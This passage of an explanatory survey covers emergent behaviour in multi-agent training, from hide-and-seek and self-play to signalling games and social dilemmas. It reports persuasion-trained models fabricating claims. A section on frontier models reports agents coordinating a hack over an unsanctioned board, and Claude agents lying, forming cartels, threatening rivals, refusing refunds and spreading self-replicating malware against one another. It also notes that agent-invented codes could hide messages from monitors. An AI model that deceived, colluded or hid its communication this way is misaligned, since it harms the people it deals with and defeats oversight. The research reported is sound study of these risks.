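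Agents can learn these skills with far less training when someone sets them as a task. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) describes a test in which a lone seeker had to use a ramp to reach a hider that could not move. After 25 million time steps, the best training method succeeded 99.7% of the time, while the others averaged between 6% and 77%. Those steps equal about 100,000 full games of hide-and-seek, whereas ramp use took around 100 million games to appear in the original training. The comparison is loose, because a fixed hider is an easier opponent. But it suggests that the agents needed most of the original training to create a situation where ramps were worth using and to discover this by chance, and much less to learn the climb itself.

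Direct rewards can also speed up learning, but the resulting behaviour may no longer be emergent. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, report chasing and fort building among agents that could fly. Their hiders trained on four levels of increasing difficulty and received a reward for blocking a door or window, so the forts are weak evidence of what competition alone would produce. Kamal and colleagues also compare their 2.3 million steps with "25 million steps" for OpenAI's forts, but OpenAI's figure is in episodes of 240 steps each.

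By 2026, researchers could run the game with agents that already knew what a ramp was. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model. The hider arranges the scene, and then the seeker takes its turn. Each agent sees the world through generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. Each agent also has a "playbook", which starts out empty. After every round of five games, the agent reviews its successes and failures and adds written lessons to the playbook that it can use in the next round.

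The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to climb over a wall by round 10, so the two milestones took at most 20 and 50 games. In one game, a seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. *AgentGarten* warns against using these numbers to compare learning efficiency directly, because the 2019 agents had to learn even basic movement from scratch. The pretrained model may also have read about OpenAI's experiment, which was widely discussed online, and so have known already that forts and ramps work. The agents still had to learn how to carry out such plans from images alone, and they kept those lessons as text. The milestones stop at ramp use, so they don't show whether such agents would go on to find defences and loopholes as the original ones did.

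## What competition teaches language models

Language models start with knowledge from human text, so it is harder to tell what competition adds than it was with the hide-and-seek agents. Two experiments published in 2025 used self-play to improve reasoning without human-written exercises. In a third, models that competed for an audience's approval became more persuasive and, in most comparisons, less truthful.

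### Problems a model sets for itself

Companies commonly train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that people have collected. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes the problems and solves them. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. The system runs the program twice, rejects it if it fails or gives inconsistent results, and otherwise records the output. As the solver, the model works out a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The system checks the answer by running the code.

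The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts at the task that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

Suppose the solver tries each task eight times. The proposer receives a reward of 0.25 for a task solved six times, 0.75 for one solved twice, and nothing for one solved every time or never. The reward grows with the number of failures as long as at least one attempt succeeds, so it is highest, at 0.875, for a task solved only once. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe this as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, old tasks bring smaller rewards and the proposer has to find harder ones, which makes this an autocurriculum.

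In the main experiments, a coding version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, with 7 billion parameters practised only on code, but its average score on maths benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Larger models gained more. The average gain across both subjects was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 13 for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2.

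The contest between the two roles explains only a small part of this. The full method raised the overall average of the general version of Qwen2.5 from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average still reached 45.4. Most of the improvement came from practising on a large supply of problems with checkable answers. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 46.7, so self-play roughly matched ordinary training without the human examples.

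The model developed some habits that the researchers had not planned. When it wrote programs, it often wrote a step-by-step plan in comments between the lines of code. The researchers had removed comments from the programs that started the process, but the model had presumably seen plenty of commented code in its original training. When it had to find an input, it tried one candidate after another and compared each result with the target, and its answers to these tasks grew longest. The Llama version once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", though one passage is not enough evidence that the model had acquired such a goal.

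*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides broader evidence that self-play can make models less safe. It repeated the Absolute Zero training on two Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and found that their safety scores declined as training went on. The rewards depend only on whether tasks are valid, suitably hard and correctly solved, so they would do nothing to preserve earlier safety training.

### Games between copies of a model

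*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the more familiar kind of self-play, in which a model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and learned only from the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Some roles are easier than others. The player who moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, for example, so a win from that position is weaker evidence of good play. The method therefore keeps a running average of the results, b, for each role in each game, and trains on the difference between the result R and that average:

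A = R − b

If first players average 0.4, the correction subtracts 0.4 from each first player's result, so a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, training became unstable. The model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

With the correction, the games improved scores on eight benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge. The averages show that models with less earlier training gained most:

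| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base version | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B, base version | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. This raised its average to 39.7, a gain about half as large as the one from self-play. An adapting opponent also mattered, because models that trained against a fixed opponent improved at first and then levelled off once they had found ways to exploit it.

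To see what had carried over from the games to maths, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the game-trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, which is unsurprising because few maths problems involve bets. Nobody had rewarded these methods directly. The labels show that the methods appeared in both places, but do not prove that the games caused their use in maths. Models that had already had other training gained little, which suggests that the games largely brought out abilities the base models had but seldom used.

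The transfer from games to maths contrasts with hide-and-seek, where skill at building forts helped little with new tasks. Language models write out their reasoning in both games and maths, so a habit formed in one can apply directly in the other.

### Competing for an audience

In these experiments, a program or the rules of a game decided who won. A seller or a politician wins by persuading people, and persuasive claims can be false. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models train to win this way. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

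Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read both, commented on them and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the message that the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

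For the test, the trained and untrained versions wrote messages from 1,024 new sources in each setting. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training, for text feedback only.

| Setting and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation (sales) or numbers not in the source | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
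| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

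Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Llama's posts contained far fewer invented numbers after training. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more in every hundred.

The paper's summary also reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is the margin above an even split of choices, and the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with harms from Qwen.

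### Why persuasion training favours invention

The simulated customers chose between messages without seeing the product description. One description of a watch case did not mention its material, but a trained model called it "soft and flexible silicone". If such a detail wins over 11 of the 20 customers, training reinforces the whole message, including the invented detail. The objective has no term for truth, so even a slight preference for vivid detail can add up over a thousand products. This can happen without a preference for false claims in particular, as long as some of them persuade customers and carry no penalty.

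*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of this mechanism. The model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. If the juror moved from 0.10 to 0.96, the prosecutor earned 0.86.

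After 100 training steps against a juror who was hard to convince, two Qwen3 models increased that change from 0.49 and 0.37 to 0.86. Their invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do. Because the prosecutor had no rival, the experiment suggests that the harm comes from rewarding persuasion alone, and that rivalry is only one way to create that reward.

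Wei and colleagues then compared 42 tactics across 8,800 trials. The tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change belief, and false information, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could increase whichever were easiest to find.

Some of the inventions were probably errors. When the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims matched the evidence, models with more persuasion training accepted more of the false ones. Further training made the models nearly perfect at spotting inventions but barely changed how often they used misleading or coercive tactics. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such tactic more than halved their number, though the models' persuasiveness then improved less. The behaviour changed when the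 reward did, which is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Instructions are a weaker remedy. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes six ways of telling competing sellers in a simulated marketplace to be honest. Most barely changed the level of fabrication. Only a warning that named a penalty to the seller's reputation made a substantial difference, and only for two of the four models.

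### Weak points in the evidence

"Moloch's Bargain" used an audience of personas based on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, but the use of invented numbers in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience.

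The gain in persuasiveness carried over to a test with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The test did not establish whether false claims caused the gain, or whether training on real customers would have the same effect. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. A real seller also faces returns and bad reviews, which the simulation left out.

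The measures of falsehood were crude. For elections and social media, GPT-4o checked whether a message contained a number that was not in the source. This would flag a correct figure from general knowledge and miss a lie without numbers. For sales, it checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive practices, which is not quite the same as being false. People reviewed 20 messages for each check and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them in four cases and 16 in the fifth. GPT-4o had passed only ten of each 20 as harmless. That is too few to detect an error rate of 1% or 2%, and some of the rates in the table are no larger than that. The smallest increases, especially in sales, are therefore weak evidence on their own.

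These checks also do not show an intention to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a stricter test. It first uses a neutral question to confirm that an agent knows what a customer is owed, then looks for false denials. El and Zou made no comparable check, so their results cover false statements regardless of cause.

Both persuasion studies trained small models (at most 14 billion parameters) and used language models as the audience and judge. The Old Bailey experiment makes the general finding more credible because it used a different task, training method and definition of fabrication. Neither study shows how strong the effect would be in a much larger model with extensive safety training.

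### Multi-agent training of frontier models

Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models to work with other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the best-documented case. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the model to create and direct up to 100 sub-agents. The training penalises it when work that looks parallel brings no real progress.

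This training is cooperative, and cooperation can also spread beyond its intended setting. METR (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes training agents to serve under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to one another. This explanation is tentative because much about the models' training remains unclear.

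The clearest case involving competition is Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run rival simulated vending businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out when training Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This comparison is stronger evidence than a bad result from a single model, but it does not show which kind of training was responsible, because Anthropic removed both at once.

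Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 5 also used misaligned tactics against suppliers to get better prices in a related test, Vending-Bench 2. Conflict can also arise without a market. Anderson describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) in which Claude agents in a shared codebase had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

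## How agents come to share a language

Unlike language models, which have learned human words before any contest begins, agents that start with random weights can communicate only if they also come to agree on what their signals mean. David Lewis's 1969 work on convention includes a simple model of how two agents might do this, called the signalling game, and most later experiments are versions of it.

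### Lewis's signalling game

One player, the sender, sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so their interests never conflict. Suppose the fish in a lake are equally likely to be in the north or the south. A lookout on a hill sees them and raises a red or blue flag, and a boat then goes north or south.

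The lookout has four possible strategies and so does the boat, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the average payoff for each.

| Lookout | Boat: north on red, south on blue | Boat: south on red, north on blue | Boat: always north | Boat: always south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red for north, blue for south** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Blue for north, red for south** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always red** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
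| **Always blue** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two pairs of strategies allow perfect communication, and Lewis called them signalling systems. They work equally well, so whichever one the players adopt is a convention. Some pairs that allow only poor communication are equilibria too. If the lookout always raises red and the boat always goes north, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, even though the flag carries no information.

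Reward can still lead the players to a signalling system without discussion. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) describes a common learning rule using urns. The lookout has one urn for each place the fish can be, and each urn starts with a red ball and a blue ball. The boat has one urn for each flag, with a ball marked north and a ball marked south. To make a choice, a player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn.

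At first every choice is equally likely. Suppose the first success comes when the fish are in the north, the lookout raises red and the boat goes north. The lookout now raises red for north two times in three, and the boat goes north on red two times in three. When the fish are in the south, a red flag now sends the boat south only a third of the time, while a blue flag still does so half the time. After this one chance success, blue therefore earns a reward more often than red when the fish are in the south, so the lookout's urn for south tends to fill with blue balls and both players lean towards the same system.

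Traditional models of large populations that mix at random always end with everyone using one of the two signaling systems, according to *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022). In the paper's simulations, agents could choose their partners, and some stable groups combined the two systems. With more than two states, players can also get stuck with a partial code, in which one signal covers several states.

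### Signals between neural networks

Neural networks can play the game with inputs as complicated as photographs. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used a version called a referential game, in which the sender has to tell the receiver which of two images is the target. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks two of 463 kinds of object, such as a cat and an apple, takes a photograph of each and makes one the target.
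2. The sender receives both images, target first, as lists of numbers from an image-recognition network.
3. The sender gives every symbol in its vocabulary a probability and emits one symbol. The vocabulary has 10 or 100 symbols, and none has a meaning at the start.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two images in random order, and picks an image.
5. Both earn 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes rewarded choices more likely.

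After training, the agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games in every version. One sender, built to compare the two images feature by feature, used at most 58 of the 100 symbols. A more generic sender used only two, which roughly separated living things from non-living ones. That division doesn't separate cats from dogs, so the near-perfect scores imply that the sender's choice of symbol also depended on other differences between the images.

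Later experiments suggested that such codes often depend on low-level visual features instead of the objects in the picture. Lazaridou and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded in 92% to 100% of games, and their symbols matched human categories slightly better.

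In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) placed agents in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks, where they could move as well as talk. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a particular landmark, and all shared the reward. At every time step, an agent could emit one of 20 symbols for the others to hear.

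The agents developed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in larger groups, for one another. They usually gave the action first, because a listener that heard "go to" could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. They developed no symbol for a landmark if it was the only one in the world. In tests the agents scored −0.39 on average with the symbols and −0.92 without them. Without symbols, an agent that the others could see would point to a landmark by looking at it. If the others could not see where it was looking, it led the way there, and if they could not see it at all, it pushed them.

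The designers had helped this language along. They added a reward for predicting the other agents' goals, and another for keeping the vocabulary small. Each use of symbol k earned

log(nₖ / (α + n − 1))

where nₖ is the number of times the agents had used that symbol, n is the number of times they had used any symbol, and α is a constant. A symbol that makes up a tenth of all use earns about −2.3, and one that makes up a hundredth earns about −4.6, so popular symbols become more popular. With three agents, three actions and three landmarks there are 27 possible requests, but nine symbols are enough if each names one part of the request. Nobody wrote the grammar, but the reward favoured a vocabulary that suits one.

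### Testing whether a signal is used

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents earned much more reward with symbols than without, which is good evidence that they used them. Other common evidence can mislead. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages relate to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the other agent does. They found positive signalling without positive listening.

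Their agents played games with payoff tables that changed at random every round, and could send a message before acting. One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the amount of information an agent's message carries about its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and takes action a, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages. The measure is zero if messages and actions are unrelated. In games with two actions it averaged 0.202, which would suggest that the agents were announcing their moves. Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery. The measure was still 0.198, even though the recipients could not have learned anything from those messages.

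The same layers of the network produced both the message and the action, which created a correlation between them that served no purpose. When separate networks produced each, the measure fell to 0.028.

One way to test whether a message affects the agent receiving it is to hold the situation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and see whether that agent's choice changes. This is more reliable than cutting the channel after training, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages meant nothing. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games tested, the message made almost no difference. The problem is smaller in a referential game, where the receiver has no other way to find out which image is the target.

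An agent that both sends and receives messages may use one code for sending and another for receiving. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) calls a language symmetric if an agent uses words in the same way in both roles. Without symmetry, the group has separate codes for particular pairings of agents.

### Codes built from parts

Human language is compositional. The meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who understands "blue circle" and "red square" can understand "blue square" the first time they hear it. A holistic code instead has a separate, unrelated signal for each meaning.

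Researchers often measure compositionality by topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among messages. The distance between two meanings can be the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages the number of symbols one must change to turn one into the other. Consider two codes for four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
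| Red circle | ax | ax |
| Red square | ay | by |
| Blue circle | bx | bx |
| Blue square | by | ay |

In code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Any two messages differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in attributes, so the topographic similarity is 1. Code B uses the same four messages and also identifies every object, but its messages for a red circle and a blue square differ by one symbol, while those for a red circle and a red square differ by two. Its topographic similarity is −0.5.

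Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested when agents develop something like code A. A questioner had to find out two attributes, such as colour and shape, of an object that only the answerer could see. The 64 objects combined four colours, four shapes and four line styles. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guessed. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were then tested on the rest. They learned the training objects perfectly in all three settings.

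| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, which did not help it describe new objects. Twelve symbols were enough to give each colour, shape and style its own symbol, but the agents used them differently in the first and second rounds. In the last setting, the answerer had no memory of the earlier round and could not tell the two apart, so its answer to a question about colour had to mean the same thing in both. Kottur and colleagues concluded that compositional language does not develop without a specific need for it. They changed both vocabulary and memory in the last setting, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

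Sixty-four objects is also a small number. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) varied the number of objects in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, using up to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. The listener had to state every attribute instead of choosing among candidates. The agents had no limit on memory and more possible messages than they needed. When there were enough combinations of attributes, they described new ones almost perfectly.

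The successful codes were often not compositional. Accuracy on new combinations was significantly related to any of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 settings. In one setting, codes with more than 98% accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one code that used three symbols to describe two attributes. The listener could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol meant almost nothing by itself, but it resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) cites another study, from 2019, that also found codes with low compositionality scores that worked on new inputs.

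A code can also look more compositional than it is. Freeborn discusses a game with four states in which one signal stands for the type of clothing and another for the colour. A standard receiver that learns from reward treats each pair of signals as a single unit. If one signal goes missing, the receiver can infer nothing from the other, although a person who heard only "red" would still know the colour. Freeborn solves this with a receiver that also learns from each signal separately.

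### Learning from a limited sample

If agents can handle new combinations without a compositional code, the usefulness of such codes does not fully explain why human languages are compositional. Iterated learning offers another explanation. In each generation, a learner sees some of the previous learner's messages, works out a code from them, and produces the messages the next learner will see.

Suppose there are 16 objects, in four colours and four shapes, and each learner sees the messages for only eight of them. If the code is holistic, with an unrelated message for each object, the learner has to invent the other eight messages, so half the code may change in every generation. If one symbol gives the colour and another the shape, eight examples will usually include every colour and every shape, and the learner can reconstruct the whole code. Regular patterns therefore survive, while irregular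 messages keep changing until they happen to fit a pattern learners can infer. This requires no reward for regularity, as long as learners extend patterns to cases they have not seen.

Freeborn cites a 2008 experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which participants learned artificial codes through iterated learning. As this account predicts, they quickly arrived at codes with reusable parts. Mordatch and Abbeel point out that computer models of iterated learning had tended to rely on rules designed in advance.

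Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) tested one step of the process by freezing a trained neural network speaker and training new listeners to understand it. Listeners learned more compositional codes faster, with a correlation of up to 0.87, though it was only about 0.35 for listeners with a different kind of network. However, *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) reports experiments with hand-written codes in which agents could learn a non-compositional code as fast as a compositional one, or faster, depending on the task.

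### Message length, difficulty and group size

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in messages between neural networks. Their speaker described 1,000 inputs in messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 13% of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The speaker used long messages for almost everything and the longest ones for the most common inputs.

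Long messages are easier for the listener to tell apart and take the speaker no extra effort, whereas people save effort by being brief. When the researchers added a penalty for length, speakers gave the common inputs the shorter messages. Speakers had no preference for long messages before training, so the preference came from learning together with a listener.

Most of these experiments involved two agents and an easy task. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) made the task harder by having the listener choose among as many as 1,024 photographs from a collection of 1.4 million. With 1,024 candidates, training became unstable and average accuracy during training fell to 76%, compared with 98.9% for 20 candidates. Penalizing sudden changes to the speaker's policy raised accuracy to 98.3%.

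Training with more candidates produced better codes, but the difference was clear only on a harder test. Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% when choosing among 16 new images. When choosing among 1,024 new images, they scored 87%, 93% and 96% respectively. Topographic similarity did not predict these results, which suggests that it is a poor measure for natural photographs, which have no clear list of attributes.

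Adding more agents brought little or no consistent benefit, which was surprising because larger human communities tend to have more systematic languages. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) reproduced this discrepancy and investigated whether differences among the agents could explain it. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* proposes dividing the agents into fixed pairs and limiting how much they adapt to agents outside their pair.

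### The Facebook negotiation bots

Agents that begin with a human language can lose it, which is called language drift. The best-known case comes from Facebook, where Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots in 2017 to negotiate with one another over a set of items. Netimperative reported from the researchers' paper that the bots learned some recognisable tactics, such as feigning interest in something they did not want so that they could give it up later as a "compromise".

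The bots also stopped using normal English, because nothing in their training rewarded them for using it. Two agents that change together can communicate in a shorthand that makes no sense to a person. According to Gizmodo, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The researchers adjusted the training to keep the bots to English because, as Mike Lewis explained, "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

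In June, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) described the change without alarm. At the end of July, other outlets began to claim that Facebook had shut the bots down in a panic. An Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The story was false. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explained that the bots were part of a research project, not a product, and that the researchers had changed the program rather than abandoned it. Batra called the coverage irresponsible. Researchers already knew about drift, which follows from rewarding agents for a result but not for staying understandable.

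Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried to keep a code close to human language by alternating the sender's training between the referential game and ordinary object naming. The sender then used the names it had learned as signals, even for images that contained none of the named objects. For example, it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea. When people took the receiver's place, they chose the right image 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

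### Language models that invent codes

Language model agents start with a shared human language, so researchers now ask what makes them change it or build a new one. If the models' weights stay fixed, a new code can exist only in their instructions and memory. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that the earliest experiment of this kind used one Llama 3 70B model as both sender and receiver. A model that plays both roles may understand an invented code because it would have made the same choices as the sender, so its success is weaker evidence that two agents have worked out a code together.

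*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models* keeps the models' weights fixed and changes their prompts instead. The models play a referential game, and another model reads the scored results and proposes better instructions. This game needs a different signal for each object, unlike a naming game, where a group only has to agree on one word. The models can fail by using the same signal for many objects, because the receiver then has to guess which object is meant.

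*From Signals to Structure* (2026) reports that the design of the agents' memory helps drive language emergence. In Kottur and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a compositional code developed only when the answerer had no memory of the first round. Their agents stored the code in their weights, so the answerer could use it without that memory. Language models with fixed weights cannot store a new code this way.

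Models that can process images can also alter the language they already have. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had such models describe a target image, such as a flag, so that another model could pick it out from similar ones. When communication is tightly limited, the models may coin new words and symbols. The receiver's success rate measures how well such a code works, even if no person can read it. But codes that only the agents understand could hide their messages from the people who monitor them.

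## How norms and punishment arise among trained agents

Agents' interests conflict in a social dilemma, unlike in a signalling game, where both agents gain when they understand each other. A group in a social dilemma therefore needs some way to make selfishness less rewarding. Since 2017, researchers have put learning agents into simulated dilemmas and given them ways to hurt one another, to see whether anything like a norm develops.

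### Cooperation as a learned course of action

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect cooperates or defects with a single move, but a fishing crew that wants to protect the stock has to make a series of decisions over a whole season. It decides where to go, how much to catch and when to stop, and it sees only part of what the other boats do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a situation a sequential social dilemma. In these dilemmas, cooperation and defection are policies that agents have to learn, and one policy can be more cooperative than another.

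The definition compares the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies. R is what each agent earns if both cooperate, and P if both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a social dilemma if:

- R > P
- R > S
- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating is better than taking turns to exploit each other
- T > R, which gives agents a motive of greed, or P > S, which gives them a motive of fear

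The prisoner's dilemma in the first section has R = −1, P = −3, T = 0 and S = −5, so it meets every condition and gives players both motives. In a sequential game, the rules don't list these payoffs, so the researchers train some policies in settings that favour cooperation and others in settings that favour defection, play them against each other and average the results.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when hits removed the rival for a long time. If apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even agents trained to value distant rewards did not learn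 to attack.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Both games can be prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to payoff tables, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The larger networks helped agents learn these harder skills. A forecast based only on payoffs would have missed this difference, and the result gives no reason to expect that more capable agents will generally be more cooperative or more aggressive.

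### A shared resource

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents leave. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without stripping it, because it would have borne the whole loss.

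Groups went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents were poor harvesters and apples stayed plentiful. They could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, but they found no benefit in it and stopped using it. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

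The harvest recovered from around episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to use the beam. At first they fired it to keep rivals away from the last few apples, and later they fired it even when apples were common. Some agents were therefore always out of the game, which left fewer to harvest and let the apples grow back. The total harvest ended slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

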